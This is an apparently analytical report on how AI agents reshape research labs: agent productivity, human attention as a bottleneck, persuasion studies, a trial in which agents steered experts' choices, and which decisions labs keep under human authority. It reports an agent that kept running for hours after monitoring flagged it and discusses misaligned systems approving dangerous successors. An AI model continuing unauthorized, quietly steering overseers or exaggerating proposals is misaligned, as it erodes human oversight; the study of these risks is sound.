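The extra code doesn't seem to have been worse. Engineers deleted or reversed agents' code within 90 days about as often as code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. But code can survive 90 days without being very useful. According to an earlier finding, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but The State of AI notes that Anthropic itself called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

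The Anthropic Institute, the part of the company that published the employment study, also estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leads" seems to mean something like level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises and approves. This measure is closer to what matters than hours or lines of code, but a quarter of the work may include much less than a quarter of the important decisions. If Claude led only minor projects, people would still be setting the company's direction.

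Faster improvement in the models themselves would be better evidence that research had sped up, but it can be seen only once the new models exist, and extra compute can also cause it. Extra compute could also have raised OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, since the company's supply of compute had grown significantly since 2025.

### Where agents still need people

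In November OpenAI published a second report, on where its agents' performance is still uneven. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

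The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent for writing inference and serving code, the software that delivers finished models to users. Reflection kept two people on call around the clock to do this monitoring. An agent that succeeds four times in five could let them sleep through most nights, but the lab would still need an on-call rota for the times it fails.

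In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November figure of 35 percent is compatible with this because it is the share of all tasks, including failures, that agents completed without help. For example, if agents attempt 100 such tasks, finish 35 alone, finish 45 with help and fail at 20, they complete 35 percent without help, but 45 of their 80 successes, or 56 percent, involve a person.

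Each intervention counts once, whether it is a one-word answer or an hour of debugging. Even a short intervention can be disruptive. A researcher who gives an agent a six-hour task and has to answer two questions along the way saves most of the six hours, but must keep the task in mind while working on something else.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

At Anthropic, agents spent about 80 percent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and an account in 华尔街见闻. The article's online description instead attributes 80 percent of session delays to people, which would be a much weaker finding. In a ten-hour session, 80 percent of the time is eight hours, while 80 percent of the delays would be 48 minutes if the delays totaled one hour.

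The meaning of the six-to-one ratio depends on whether it includes the time agents spent waiting. If it doesn't, then for every hour an employee worked, agents worked about six hours and spent about 24 more waiting in open sessions. If it does, agents worked only about 1.2 hours for each employee hour. The study's wording, "hours worked by AI agents", favors the first reading.

An agent waiting for an answer isn't necessarily a problem. It needs little computing power while it waits, and an engineer may leave a session open over lunch because nothing in it is urgent. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

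Agents can write more than employees have time to read. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long employees would need to read everything their agents produced in a week, at 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, finance and accounting staff 43, and engineering and research staff 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

At that speed, 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. An engineer who spent one full working day a week reading would read about 2 percent of it. Much of the rest is probably not worth reading, because agents write a lot while trying things that don't work. But the engineer has to choose which 2 percent to read, and a serious error may be in the rest. Checking code also usually takes longer than reading it.

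Employees have responded by building ways to supervise agents without reading everything. They write standing instructions, set up dashboards, and have one agent review another's work. One agent sorts the requests other agents make. The study calls this "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10 percent in the fall of 2025 to 22 percent the following spring, and it was highest in infrastructure, at 29 percent. Because these figures are shares of Claude sessions, they leave out the time people spend thinking about an agent's answer or discussing it with a colleague.

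The agents make this harder because they judge urgency poorly. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they need help opening a juice box as when they have cut a finger. Hochstein connects this to research on automation from more than twenty years ago. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued then that a machine needs some understanding of people's goals and current state to work well with them. If an agent has no information about the failed training run its engineer is handling, it can't determine that its question about a file name should wait.

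Managing agents is only partly like managing people. The engineer still has to explain a task clearly, check the result and decide which agent to answer first, but doesn't have to win an agent's support for a project or get it promoted. Most of the new work is therefore coordination, with little of the persuasion involved in managing people.

### Why the other work takes a larger share

Social work as a whole, like the deciding stage in the earlier example, can take up a larger share of people's time without getting any harder. If it takes 20 of a project's 100 hours and agents make the other 80 hours of work ten times faster, the project shrinks to 28 hours and the share spent on social work rises from 20 to 71 percent.

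In general, if social work starts as a share *s* of the time and everything else becomes *k* times faster, its new share is *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*). If social work starts at 20% of the time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else were instant, the project would be only five times faster.

This leaves out the new work of managing agents. If that takes 12 hours per project, the social share comes out lower, because there is more of everything else:

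| Hours per project | Before agents | Execution ten times faster | The same, plus managing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and experiments | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Managing agents | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Social and organizational work | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 40 |
| Social share | 20% | 71% | 50% |

Researchers who finish projects sooner will probably start more of them instead of working shorter weeks. The researcher in this example used to spend 8 hours of a 40-hour week on social work. In the last column she spends 20, because she completes two and a half times as many projects and each still needs 20 hours of social work. OpenAI similarly wrote in its September report that the least automatable tasks will take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

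Anthropic's calendars show that the median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, a much smaller change than in the example. If each project still needed the same amount of meeting time, staff would be completing only about 20 percent more projects, even though engineers were making five times as many commits. Each project may now involve more code but no more decisions, or agents may have made meetings shorter or unnecessary. Even nontechnical employees at Anthropic have agents that watch their email and calendars, write to-do lists from messages and brief them before meetings. Both explanations could be partly right, and meetings are only one part of social work.

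Agents may not have caused the increase. Anthropic roughly tripled in size within a year, and people in a larger company have more colleagues to consult. Quiroz-Gutierrez also attributes part of the increase to hiring in nontechnical roles, but that can't explain why meeting time rose by 16 percent among technical staff who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more time on strategy, which Hochstein says people have to talk through. This fits the calculation, but a company that tripled in size without agents might well have seen the same rise.

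The calculation may also understate the problem, because it assumes that each project needs the same amount of social work as before. Projects at a lab compete for the same chips, so each one can become harder to judge as the number of projects grows. Chen and Pachocki had at most a little over an hour for each of the 300 projects they ranked at OpenAI. With 900 projects, they would have at most about twenty minutes for each. They would have to delegate the ranking or do it with less information, and advocates who exaggerate would be harder to catch.

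### Fewer questions for colleagues

Researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues for technical help less often. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them and now uses the time to improve its systems. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, they didn't switch to another channel staffed by people, though some may have sent private messages instead. Over the same period, they used agents much more for technical help, and employees reported that agents were especially good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure.

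These questions suited agents because someone at OpenAI usually knew the answer already, and the researcher's problem was finding that person and getting some of their time. Much of the work existed because people have limited time and don't know everything their colleagues know. Agents have removed that work, whereas they have only made coding faster.

As a result, labs could lose a way of spotting problems that several teams share. An engineer who runs office hours may notice that three teams have brought in the same strange fault, but if each team takes it to a separate agent, nobody may make the connection. The loss depends mainly on how much information the agents can access. In the training project described in *No Second Run*, the infrastructure and training teams each had part of the evidence about why the model was using its specialized parts unevenly. An agent that could search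 both teams' records might have found the cause sooner than either team, while an agent limited to one team's files would have been no better placed than that team.

Anthropic seems to be moving toward letting agents see more of its internal discussion. According to the employment study, employees find private work, in unrecorded meetings and direct messages, "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". Agents can use discussions in shared channels but not conversations in a corridor. If most discussion moved to shared channels, the kind of "backroom deals" for compute that Chen described would also become harder to hide, although people could still make them in person.

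Casual contact between coworkers may have declined. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’*, reports that Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for two of Anthropic's agent products, said some employees felt lonely because they interacted with coworkers less. This is compatible with longer hours in meetings, because people hold meetings to settle something in particular, and these may not replace the unrelated conversations that often follow a quick question to the person at the next desk.

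Teaching has probably shrunk too. Junior employees fell from 21 percent of Anthropic's technical staff in early 2025 to 14 percent in 2026, or from about 2.7 to about 1.6 for every ten more experienced colleagues. The company grew so much that the number of juniors may still have risen, but each experienced engineer has fewer of them to train.

### More weight on choosing

Agents have taken over much less of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output from January to August into Epoch AI's categories. Every category grew, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

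However, the amount of text an agent writes is a poor measure of how much it helps with decisions. An agent may write thousands of lines of code for one experiment, while a recommendation to stop a project can fit in a sentence. A researcher might also ask an agent to compare the results of ten experiments, then choose the next one based on its answer. OpenAI's method could count all of that output as analysis, even if the agent had in effect made the choice. The small fraction is consistent with people making nearly all the plans, but also with agents having considerable influence over them.

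Anthropic's hiring offers some indirect evidence that choosing has become a bigger part of the job. Wilmers and colleagues used automated text coding to analyze interview scorecards for several thousand employees since 2024. For technical jobs, interviewers wrote more about autonomy and judgment and relatively less about expertise in a particular field. The share of assessments that mentioned skill with AI tools rose from about 5 to 15 percent in technical jobs and from about 7 to 28 percent in other jobs.

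Part of this change may reflect a shift toward senior hires. Juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires over roughly the same period, and interviewers would probably write more about judgment when assessing senior candidates in any year. But the fall in junior hiring seems to be partly a response to AI. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Juniors mostly carry out well-defined tasks, which agents can now often do, while managers still want people to decide which tasks are worth doing.

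They also want people who can change fields. One hiring manager expected models to remain better at some subjects than others, and wanted team members who could move wherever they were needed. In 2026, employees with at least a year at Anthropic were 50 percent more likely to change departments in any given month than in 2025. One team that used to write short texts for the company's website built a system that let Claude write them, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for the model.

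Hochstein worries about where the next senior engineers will come from if companies hire so few juniors. Labs could face a similar shortage of people with research taste. Researchers may learn which experiments are worth running partly by running many bad ones themselves, and labs are now giving that work to agents. Anthropic can hire experienced people from elsewhere for now, but that will get harder if other labs stop training them as well.

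## Can AI systems persuade, judge and take decisions inside a lab?

People still make most of the decisions at frontier labs. That could be because AI systems would decide badly, or because labs haven't let them try. Tests outside the labs help to distinguish between these explanations. AI systems already persuade strangers in text conversations better than champion debaters do, and they design some kinds of experiments more efficiently than experienced researchers. There is much less evidence that they can pick a problem worth a year's work, or keep the trust of colleagues they work with for years.

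### Persuading strangers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI system about something nonpolitical.

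| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

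The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In the last experiment, unrestricted AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

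An AI agent that argued for adding the physics data to a flagship run could similarly answer every objection within seconds, citing results from earlier runs. A research lead who read only one page about each proposal would remove much of this advantage. Expertise might help less. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Research leads know far more about training models than those people knew about policy, but the small difference is a reason not to rely on expertise.

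Chatbots persuade much less well when persuasion isn't the purpose of the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

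The three researchers concluded that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their reasoning is less reassuring for a lab, where part of a research lead's job is listening to people argue for their projects.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in experiments hasn't translated into persuasion in the real world. He sees persuasion as a rare chance to check whether progress on easily graded tasks carries over to vaguer ones, such as AI research. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be harder to turn this ability into real influence. But the missing effect in politics is fairly weak evidence about labs, because a political campaign first has to get strangers' attention, whereas a researcher's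 colleagues are paid to give theirs.

### Keeping colleagues' trust

None of the people in these experiments had to keep working with whoever tried to persuade them. A research lead hears from the same colleagues for years and learns whether their earlier claims held up. Suppose she thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be reliable, meaning nine in ten of his claims hold up, or careless, meaning only five in ten do. If his first five claims all hold up, the probability that he is reliable rises to 95 percent. If two of the five fail, it falls to 19 percent, however well he argued.

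AI systems could build a track record faster than people can. A person may need years, because testing a claim about a flagship run can take months. Thousands of copies of one model make claims every day, and a lab could check many of the smaller claims within a week. But the copies share the same weaknesses, and a thousand correct claims about software bugs are poor evidence that the model knows which architecture will scale. A lab may also replace the model several times a year, and the old model's record may not apply to its successor.

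Colleagues also trust each other because each has a reputation to lose. A researcher who exaggerates may get chips this month but will have to ask the same people again next quarter. An AI agent has no promotion to win, which removes one motive for exaggerating, but it also has no reputation of its own to protect. Whether it exaggerates depends on what its training rewarded, which its colleagues can't easily observe.

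### How agents steer experts' judgment

A randomized trial at Anthropic came closer to lab work. It tested whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as the usual assumption. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) recruited 50 professionals in causal inference, the use of data to work out what caused an outcome. The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advice program for farmers.

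They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

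Participants chose the option their agent favored 86 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 percent. Suppose a share *d* of the decisions went whichever way the agent leaned, and people made the rest without regard to it, so that half of those matched by luck:

*d* + (1 − *d*) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so *d* = 0.72

The coin flip therefore settled about 72 of every 100 decisions. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

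The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether it would favor expanding or ending the program, and this shifted recommendations by only 17 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips alone were enough to predict 82 percent of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that an agent can affect a conclusion more by influencing the steps toward it than by arguing for it.

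Few participants seem to have noticed, or at least acknowledged, how much they relied on the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

The participants didn't make an error by going along with the agent, because both options were defensible each time. The agent also improved their work. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An expert who has watched an agent get the code right has some reason to accept its view on a close call.

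The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Lab researchers also face the consequences of their decisions, which should make them more careful than participants advising an imaginary cooperative. But neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence in the trial.

The effect could be larger in a lab than in any single analysis, because many teams use the same model. Suppose thirty teams each choose between the same two equally good methods. If they choose independently, about 15 will pick each method. If their agents all prefer the same method and 86 percent of the teams follow that advice, about 26 will pick it. A research lead could take this for strong agreement among the teams, when most of it came from one model. The researchers suggest having agents present the best case for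 both options, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own.

### Designing experiments

The trial measured influence, not the quality of the agent's judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment in one part of research, designing experiments and interpreting their results. It gave AI systems eight new problems, such as selecting pre-training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test only proposed experiments and drew conclusions. A separate coding agent, the same one in every test, wrote and ran the code, so a system couldn't do well just by being a better programmer.

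Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, from organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to work on the problems with the same coding agent and compute. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2.

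The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. For the team in the earlier example, which can run 26 two-week experiments a year, a multiplier of 2.3 would be worth about as much as having time for 60. This assumes that the skill carries over from a single chip to a flagship lab's much larger experiments.

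Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months. The multiplier doesn't measure how far a model surpasses the expert's best score, so AI systems' speed at matching experts has improved much faster than their ability to find better solutions.

The models were still worse than the experts at an important kind of judgment, telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A researcher who rarely does this could fill a flagship run with changes that only seemed to help.

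Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' official solutions for originality. None contained a major component absent from existing research, but neither did any of the experts' solutions, so the result may mainly reflect the limits of what anyone can do with one chip for 40 hours.

Lab researchers usually have no exact score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the fall could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so 0.54 is too low for a fair comparison with them. The problems also required no coordination with other agents, and Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen what to work on.

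### Choosing problems and judging proposals

Skill at choosing research problems is harder to test, because nobody knows how the rejected problems would have turned out. Some researchers therefore compare AI systems' choices with people's. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which the task is to pick the proposal that experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers match the preferred answer an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at its lowest, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing.

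At first, the researchers' preferences matched one another's just 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose only after they had discussed the proposals and discarded the scores they were unsure of. A model's low score on TASTE may therefore reflect poor judgment or a defensible preference that the group doesn't share.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish, but acknowledges that an idea nobody pursued could still be valuable. Experts who didn't know who had written the proposals judged AI proposals outside the mainstream to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than similarly unusual human papers. This comparison favors the human papers, because people often don't publish unusual ideas that fail. A fairer comparison would include ideas that people tried and abandoned.

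A lab could also use AI to rank proposals from both people and AI systems, but language models tend to favor their own writing when they grade. In the earlier example, project C won compute because its advocate overstated its value. An AI reviewer that overrates AI-written proposals could cause the same mistake without anyone lobbying. But this bias may be easier to correct than human exaggeration, which varies from person to person. If the reviewer overrates all AI-written proposals by about the same amount, the lab can measure the error on old proposals and subtract it.

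### AI as a manager

Managers also have to get people to carry out the chosen work. In *Algorithmic management in scientific research* (2024), Maximilian Koehler and Henry Sauermann examined projects in which AI managed people, mostly members of the public who volunteered for citizen science tasks such as classifying images. The AI systems divided up and assigned the work, coordinated contributions and helped motivate the volunteers. For example, software can send a difficult image to someone who has done well on similar ones, and tell volunteers how their work has contributed.

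Assigning tasks in this way would be useful at a lab, where managers also have to match work to skills. But the volunteers worked on small, separate tasks and could leave without harming their careers. A lab manager may have to tell a researcher that two years of work won't go into the next model, then persuade her to join the project that replaced hers. Success in citizen science is weak evidence that AI could handle that conversation.

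If agents do most of the research, they won't need that kind of motivation, but they will still need coordination. The engineers at Anthropic who complained that agents treat every question as urgent were describing poor coordination. An AI manager would have to know which of a hundred blocked agents was holding up the others.

### Who decides when someone else prepares the options?

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority often belongs to whoever knows most about the options.

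In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. If the superior finds out, they choose that project. Otherwise, the superior will usually approve the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be worse and the two share enough interests. If the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

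In a hypothetical example, a research lead can properly study 60 percent of the projects that need a decision. The number of projects then triples, so she can properly study only 20 percent. Meanwhile, AI agents take over her staff's job of preparing recommendations.

| | Lead chooses | Lead approves a recommendation | Nobody knows enough to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff prepare options (*e* = 70%) | 60% | 28% | 12% |
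| AI agents prepare options (*e* = 95%) | 20% | 76% | 4% |

In the second case, the agents' recommendations determine three-quarters of the decisions. An outsider who looked only at the signatures would not see this change, because the lead signs every decision in both cases.

This isn't necessarily bad for the lab. Suppose the best project is worth 1, any other is worth 0, and the human staff recommend the best one 80 percent of the time. The lab then averages 0.60 + 0.28 × 0.8, or about 0.82, per decision. If the agents recommend the best project about 82 percent of the time, the lab gets the same average while making three times as many decisions. If they recommend it only half the time, the average falls to 0.58.

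Aghion and Tirole also explained why a superior might give up formal authority. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate the options, so letting the subordinate decide can produce better information. This reason may not apply to AI agents, which could investigate just as thoroughly without having the final say. People at a lab could then keep formal authority without losing the agents' effort, though the lab would still have to wait for them to approve decisions.

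The participants in Anthropic's trial had full formal authority over their analyses, but the agent had much of the real authority. Anthropic found that people using Claude Code generally decide what to build and let the agent decide how. In the trial, the agent's preferences about how to do the analysis helped determine what the expert recommended, so letting an agent choose the method can also give it part of the decision that the person meant to keep.

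### The decisions people keep

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research distinguish setting direction from giving authorization. Their November 2026 report found that labs had delegated decision-making to AI less than any other part of AI research, including carrying out the work and reviewing it. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and humans' only meaningful role was to set the direction.

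People also still make the largest decisions at OpenAI, and Pistillo and colleagues found that the most consequential approvals at frontier companies generally belong to senior people, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees. These are descriptions of current practice, and a company could change them. It remains unclear which decisions the companies have promised to keep in human hands. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a list might include:

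- starting a costly pre-training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model, inside the company or to the public
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which saved copy of a model to develop further
- pausing, delaying or retiring a model

Such a list would protect only formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing whether people also exercise real authority by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with genuine ones and counting how many the approvers reject. US airport security similarly tests screeners by showing images of fake weapons on their X-ray displays. Without such a test, careless approval is hard to detect. If 98 percent of an agent's proposals are sound, a manager who approves all of them without reading them will be right 98 percent of the time.

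The right to stop something also has limited value if people are slow to use it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The agent then ran for another two and a half hours, although no one had authorized it to continue.

Labs have reasons to keep people in charge even if AI systems become better at making decisions, starting with liability. If a released model causes serious harm, a court can hold the company responsible, and sometimes its executives, but it can't fine or imprison an AI system. A company that let an agent approve the release would still be liable, and would have to explain why nobody had checked the agent's decision.

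Investors have a similar interest, because a large training run can commit a lot of their money. A board can question or replace an executive who wastes it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic told prospective investors in a November filing for its stock market listing that it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research. It didn't specify which decisions.

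Labs have also made safety commitments in published frameworks, which give named roles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a part in deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Laws in California and New York now require frontier companies to publish such frameworks. The commitments respond to a problem that better performance won't necessarily solve, which is that labs can't yet guarantee that an AI system is pursuing the goals its developers intended. A system with other goals could make good decisions on ordinary matters and still approve a dangerous successor, precisely because it was capable enough to see what that would achieve.

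Competition, however, pushes labs to spend less time waiting for people. As agents speed up everything else, a lab loses more research for each day it waits, and a rival that waits less may get ahead. Signing an approval takes only a minute, but independently reviewing the evidence may take a week. A lab in a hurry can save most of that time by cutting the review short, and still truthfully report that a person approved every release.

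## Could labs reorganize research so that less of this work is needed?

Labs that lose time waiting for people could speed up approvals or organize research so that fewer questions need a person's answer. Much of the persuading and coordinating in a lab is needed because researchers have careers, private knowledge and limited time. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents now work more hours than people do, but both companies still rely on the teams, managers and meetings that human researchers needed.

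### What copies of one model could do without

In his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that people focus too much on how intelligent each AI system will be and too little on what a group of them can do because they are software. A company that wants another engineer as good as its best one has to find, hire and train one. It could copy an AI engineer almost instantly, along with everything that engineer had learned about the company's code. Patel applied the same idea to management. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't read every proposal at the company, so he learns much of what he knows through several layers of people. Copies of an AI chief executive could plan each product, review each code change and handle each negotiation with the same aims.

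In a research lab, copies would save much of the time people spend finding out who knows what. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine software upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two or three days. People would probably have spent part of that time looking for someone who understood the setting.

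Memos might also become unnecessary, as Epoch AI suggested. A copy of an AI model that can open an experiment's full log gains little from a summary that leaves out the failed attempts. Automated checks can also replace some human review. When Anthropic reexamined past failures of its claude.ai service, it found that having Claude review every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

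Copies also have no careers to protect, so they have less reason to exaggerate a project's value. But a lab could accidentally recreate that motive by rewarding agents in training for each proposal that reached the flagship run. The agents would learn to get proposals accepted, whether or not the proposals were good. The lab chooses that reward, though, so it has more control over this motive than over its employees' ambitions.

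Sharing everything also takes resources, mostly compute. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Suppose each wrote 5,000 words a day and read everything that all of them wrote. Together they would read 30,000 × 30,000 × 5,000 words, or 4.5 trillion a day. Llama 3's training data came to roughly 12 trillion words, so the agents would read that much in less than three days. Doubling the number of agents would quadruple the reading, much as the number of pairs grows in Brooks's law. The agents would have to read selectively, so copies of the same model would know different things and would again have to work out what to tell each other.

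### What factories did with electric motors

A lab may gain little from very capable agents if its organization doesn't change. The economist Paul David described a precedent, the electrification of factories, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Electrification had no clear effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, when motors supplied slightly more than half of that power. Productivity then grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade, and David linked about half of that acceleration to electric motors.

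In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. At first, many owners replaced the engine with electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines. This saved some energy, but the gains were bigger when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then use cheaper one-story buildings, arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Owners were slow to rebuild partly because their old factories still worked.

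Anthropic's experience in 2026 resembles the stage when factories used electric motors to turn their old shafts. Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person, and employees spent more time in meetings than before. If the analogy holds, these disappointing results don't rule out a large gain after a reorganization.

The analogy with factory electrification is also weak because anyone can use it to excuse a disappointing technology, while David studied one that had already succeeded. The forty-year delay is a poor guide too, since factory owners had to replace buildings, and a lab can change in an afternoon who approves an experiment.

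A lab also can't get rid of everything its teams share. An agent with a few chips of its own can start and stop a small experiment without disturbing anyone, like a machine with its own motor. But every team depends on the flagship run at once, as machines did on the old shaft. The analogy therefore gives good reason to expect much less social work around small experiments, but weaker reason to expect the same around the flagship model.

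### Why a researcher's job may be hard to split up

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, gave a reason for doubt in *Most AI Value Will Come from Broad Automation, Not from R&D* (2025). They argued that research jobs require far more than abstract reasoning, including working with other people and keeping long projects on track, and that by the time AI systems can do the whole job, they should be able to do most other jobs too. They later co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work across the economy, so they have a commercial interest in broad automation.

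Their argument is strongest if a lab has to replace each researcher with a system that does everything the researcher did, but a lab may not have to do that. One person runs experiments, writes memos and calms an annoyed colleague partly because the lab can't hire a different person for each hour of the week. A single agent doesn't have to do all of these tasks, so a lab could automate some and eliminate others.

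But somebody has to split up the job, and they can easily overlook tasks that nobody assigned. An Anthropic employee recalled that work used to run on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running. Each favor created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude is faster and creates no debt. A list of research tasks would include fixing the script but probably not the awareness that came with it. For example, an engineer who helps another team may remember a month later that a planned change would break that team's code.

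AI agents could replace staff's awareness of another team's work if they can search both teams' records. Agents also don't need to owe anyone a favor before they help, so favors matter less as fewer people remain. The difficulty may be greatest during the transition, when staff still need one another's goodwill but have fewer chances to earn it.

Another objection is that organization could be part of what makes AI systems capable. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, suggests that artificial general intelligence may arrive as societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. People would then have to learn to coordinate and govern these societies. Research might take this form because different models may catch flaws in one another's work that copies of a single model would all tend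 to miss. Different models may also disagree about what to do next, and the lab would need a way to settle those disagreements.

A related objection is that choosing what to work on matters most, and people still do most of the choosing. Anthropic replied that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, it argued, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. Even if Claude never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

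This answer works better for taste than for the rest of the social work. If every researcher directs ten times as many experiments, they will all want more chips and have more changes to get into the flagship run.

### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have tried

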